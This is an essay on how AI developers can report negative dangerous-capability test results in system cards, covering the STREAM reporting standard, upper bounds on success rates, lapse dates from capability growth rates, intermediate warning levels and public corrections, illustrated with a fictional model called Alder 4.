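| The threshold, and what would have counted as crossing it | Readers can see whether the developer moved the line afterwards | Judgment, following practice in medicine |
| How confident the developer is | An interval covers chance, but not weak tests | Judgment, and experiments in which vague hedges cost more trust than ranges |
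| The date on which the finding lapses | New models and methods make it out of date | Judgment, using measured rates of progress |
| What would change it | A later correction will surprise people less | Judgment, and experiments in which admitted uncertainty softened later bad news |
| Who checked it | The developer usually sells the model | Judgment |

The advice with the best experimental support is to follow the result with a plain sentence about the remaining risk. Such a sentence helped readers in the experiment with rapid COVID-19 tests. Nobody has tested all eight parts together or tried them on readers of system cards.

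All eight parts concern what the model can do. The developer should state the risk separately, because test scores alone can't determine it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biological tests of AI models are from an estimate of real-world risk.

"Who checked it" should include what the checker did. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Reviewing such answers is useful, but it is not the same as repeating the tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency. A developer could cover these points by stating who paid the evaluator, what it saw and what it was free to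 publish.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

Developers can use an existing format. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Some criteria are alternatives, depending, for example, on whether people or a model grades the test.

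| Group | What STREAM asks for | What it leaves to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability in question, and the scores that would rule the ability in or out | Where to draw those lines |
| Test construction | The number of questions, the scoring and the graders | Whether the test is a good one |
| Elicitation | The model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and budget | How much effort is enough |
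| Performance | Scores with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and any other conditions tested | Which score to put first |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another comparison | Which people to compare the model with |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have reversed it, predictions, time for review and disagreements | How to word the summary |

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer for each criterion. In one, a fictional developer has registered in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, because the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. In another, three of the eight members of a safety team disagree with the risk rating, and the report summarises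 each member's objection.

STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test by describing it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

STREAM requires developers to give some measure of uncertainty but accepts a standard error, which can mislead when a finding is negative. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. If the model never succeeds, p is zero and so is the standard error, even after only ten attempts. A developer could then report "0% ± 0%", which looks like certainty. Developers should instead report the upper bound on the success rate.

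STREAM puts conclusions about ability and risk in the same criterion, so separating them is up to the writer. Its first version covers only benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift trials. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 mainly from expert red teaming, so even a perfect STREAM score would not have covered most of the evidence for that conclusion.

Kaur offers a template for red teaming in which testers report the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, what counts as one trial, how often the method works on a model known to have the ability, and the strongest claim the numbers support. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Developers already have these numbers when they finish a test, so publishing them would take little extra work.

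### One result written three ways

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, Alder 4, could break into a well-defended company network for a user with ordinary computer skills. The model attacks 60 simulated networks, once each, and fails every time. A whole attack takes a professional about 40 hours, and the model's best attempt completes steps that account for 10 of them. Professionals break into 27 of the 30 networks they try, so the task is possible.

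An overconfident developer might write this headline and paragraph:

> Alder 4 cannot carry out cyberattacks. We tested it extensively on realistic company networks, and it failed every time. The model poses no meaningful cyber risk and is safe to release.

A developer that is mainly afraid of being proved wrong might write:

> We found no evidence that Alder 4 can attack well-defended networks. However, all evaluations have limitations, and we cannot rule out that it could do so under some conditions. We will continue to monitor its cyber capabilities.

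A sound version would be longer:

> In January 2027, we tested whether Alder 4 could break into a well-defended company network without human help, for a user with ordinary computer skills and no inside knowledge. It attacked 60 simulated networks once each and broke into none, but its true success rate could be as high as about 5%. At that rate, someone who attacked 20 companies would probably get into at least one. The model ran without safeguards and had standard hacking tools and eight hours for each attempt. We did not test repeated attempts on the same network or extra training, and either could raise the rate. Our threshold for stronger protections is a 10% success rate. Before testing, we told the evaluator Northgate that two or more successes would mean we could not rule out a rate that high. We are about 85% confident that the model is below the threshold. Northgate read our test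 records and agrees with our conclusion, but ran no tests of its own. This finding lapses on August 15, 2027, or sooner if anyone gets the model to complete a whole attack. It covers only the model's ability, and we rate the risk separately because that also depends on our safeguards and on who the attackers are.

| Overconfident | Over-hedged | Sound | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot" | "no evidence" | None of 60 | One later success would disprove "cannot", and "no evidence" doesn't show how hard anyone looked |
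| "cyberattacks" | "cyber capabilities" | Breaking into a well-defended network without help | The model may be good at smaller tasks, such as finding flaws |
| "failed every time" | "some uncertainty" | Up to about 5% | Readers need to know how much uncertainty there is |
| "extensively" | "inherent limitations" | Tools, hours and two named gaps | Readers can judge the effort and ask for the missing tests |
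| "realistic" | Nothing about the networks | "simulated" | Real networks may be easier or harder |
| "safe to release" | No threshold | 10%, with a rule set in advance | Readers can check the verdict against the line |
| No confidence level | "cannot rule out" | About 85% | A probability can later prove too high or too low |
| "no meaningful cyber risk" | "may or may not pose additional risk" | A separate risk rating | The test measured only ability |
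| No date | "continue to monitor" | A test date and a lapse date | A promise to monitor commits the developer to nothing |
| No checker | No checker | Northgate, and what it did | Readers can tell a review from a repeat of the tests |

The rule about two successes comes from the same kind of calculation as the upper bound. With no successes in 60 attempts the 95% upper bound is 4.9%, and with one it is 7.7%, so either result would rule out a 10% success rate. With two it is just over 10%. It would take at least 11 successes to show that the true rate is above 10%. Two to ten successes leave the question open, so the developer should decide in advance how to handle such a result. The cautious choice is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

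Stating the threshold also lets readers object to it. They could reasonably argue that 10% is far too lenient if a model with a 5% success rate would probably get into one company in 20. The first two versions don't give readers enough information to make that argument.

The developer's 85% is lower than the 95% used for the upper bound because the bound accounts only for chance in the 60 attempts. Alder 4 might also have done better with other tools, or the simulated networks might have been harder than real ones. No formula gives the 85%, so the developer could ask its staff to write down their own estimates before discussing them, and publish the range as well as the average.

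### Setting a lapse date

People may find better ways to use Alder 4, and the developer will release newer models. STREAM asks for a prediction of how much the model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer will publish the weights. It also asks when a model in the same family might reach a threshold.

If ability grows at a steady rate, the time left is:

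time left = doubling time × log₂(growth needed)

Alder 4 completed 10 hours' worth of a 40-hour attack, so the length of task it can complete would have to double twice for it to finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, two doublings would take about seven months, so if testing ended on January 15, the finding should lapse around August 15.

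Other measurements give later dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 and 196 days over the full period. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
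| METR, January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2026, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| METR, January 2026, full period | 196 days | 12.9 months |

The choice of rate can move the date by almost six months, so the developer should say which one it used. The date depends just as much on the estimate of the remaining gap. If better tools could already get Alder 4 through 20 hours' worth of the attack, only one doubling would remain, and the margin would shrink to 3.6 months. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, while the developer measured Alder 4's best attempt, so using METR's rate assumes that both grow equally fast.

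A rate of progress measured on software tasks may not hold in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes models easier to train. Progress on tasks that require judgment may be slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

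Biology involves slow experiments as well as judgment, and SecureBio considers biological risk harder to observe and measure than cyber risk. We therefore shouldn't assume that progress in biology follows METR's rate, though it isn't necessarily slower.

"Fourfold" may not have a clear meaning there. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Task length is measured in hours, but going from 20 hours to 40 may be much harder than going from 10 to 20. A score on a virology quiz can't grow fourfold if it starts above 25%.

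A developer could let a biological finding lapse at its next major release or after a fixed period, perhaps six months, whichever comes first. The length of that period is a judgment call. Uplift trials take too long to repeat for every model, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose using scores from cheap benchmarks to predict how much a new model would help people. The developer would run another trial as an occasional check, or when the prediction passed a preset limit. The old finding could also lapse when the prediction passed that limit.

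When a finding lapses, the developer should retest the model or mark the finding as out of date. A lapsed finding doesn't mean that the model has the capability, and the developer should say so if readers are likely to think otherwise.

### Warning levels below the threshold

Two system cards can give the same verdict even though the newer model is much more useful. Intermediate warning levels would show the difference. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, first proposed them, though its author admits to not being "expert enough to define the specific levels".

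One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add levels between them based on things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help and how much they have to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to safeguards for each level. Partial progress toward a weapon would then be a reason to add safeguards, and the developer would have to justify leaving them out.

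For example, the estimated time saved in Anthropic's 16-hour exercise rose from 8.4 working days with Opus 5.5 to 15 with Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had set a warning level at 10 days, it could have reported in November that Mythos 5.2 was "below CB-2, but past the 10-day level". The 10-day level is invented, and a good level is easy to choose after seeing the results.

Others have suggested similar triggers for governments. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee (2026) links the hazardous abilities of specialised biological tools to policy responses in an "if-then" framework. A government that has agreed what it will do at each level of capability can start preparing before a model reaches the highest level.

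More levels also mean more announcements, and some will look like false alarms. If crossing a level only adds a paragraph to a system card, readers will probably learn to skip the announcements. Crossing a level should therefore require some action. Nobody has tested whether earlier, smaller warnings make people take the final one more or less seriously.

### Corrections, predictions and tests on readers

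A developer that learns a finding was wrong should correct it at the top of the original system card, and repeat the old claim next to the new one. It should also say whether the model, the test or its own judgment has changed. For Alder 4, it might write, "In January, the model succeeded in none of 60 attempts. With a new tool, it succeeds in 14 of 60. The January count was accurate, but we were wrong to conclude that the model was below our threshold."

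Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) similarly revisits a forecast, made on January 14, of the length of software task that the best models would complete half the time by the end of the year. The central guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecasts seemed much too conservative.

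In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's original guess, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. Because Cotra published numbers and dates, readers can check both the forecast and the correction.

A developer could keep a public list of its negative findings, with its confidence in each, the date it lapses and the result of any retest. If the developer's confidence is well calibrated, about 15% of the findings it reports with 85% confidence should turn out to be wrong. The chance of four or more errors in ten such findings would then be only about 5%, assuming the errors are independent, so readers who saw that many would have good reason to discount the developer's next "85%". The list is useful only if the developer retests old models with the best current methods, because many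 errors would otherwise go undetected.

Some predictions may be too sensitive to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep a secure registry of plans for uplift trials, and independent experts to review the methods before the trials begin. The same registry could store a developer's predictions until it is safe to release them.

The developer should also compare versions of its summary by testing them on readers before publication. With about 200 people per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share who think the model definitely lacks the ability. The developer could also ask some participants to turn the summary into a headline and count how many include the main limitation.

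### Objections

Publishing some details could help attackers, especially in biology, where a list of a model's typical errors would show them which answers to distrust. But attackers learn very little from the number of attempts, the threshold or the date the finding lapses. STREAM lets a developer withhold dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

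Companies also keep secrets for business reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers, rather than information that could help attackers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Evaluators reporting a negative finding should likewise state what kind of evidence is missing and whether the reason is security or competition.

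Lawyers may worry that someone will quote a frank admission in court, since a developer that says it is "85% confident" has admitted a 15% chance of being wrong. California's law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so specific, dated claims are probably a better defence there than a page of general caution, though this is only a guess about how a court would see it.

The commercial objection is harder to answer. If a developer reports a success rate of up to 5%, its model may look more dangerous than that of a competitor that reports "no evidence" of the capability. In the experiments with official statistics, ranges reduced trust only slightly, but those readers were not comparing two products. Honest reporting would be less of a disadvantage if auditors or regulators required every developer to use the same format.

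Journalists and opponents will shorten whatever a developer writes, as President Trump did with the WHO's message about the coronavirus. The developer can at least write a headline that stays true when shortened. "Alder 4 broke into none of 60 test networks" is accurate even if the rest of the sentence is dropped. "Alder 4 is safe as long as our filters work" becomes a much stronger claim if someone cuts it after "safe". This advice rests on a judgment about how people quote, which none of the experiments tested, and it won't stop anyone from turning "broke into none" into "cannot".

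Readers learn little from "cannot rule out" if a developer writes it every time. Alder 4's developer could use it only when the model succeeds in two to ten of the 60 attempts. When the evidence improves, it could write "In January, we could not rule out a success rate of 4%. After 300 failed attempts, we can rule out anything above 1%." If the next model succeeds more often, its card might read "We ruled this ability out for Alder 4 but cannot rule it out for Alder 5, which succeeded four times."
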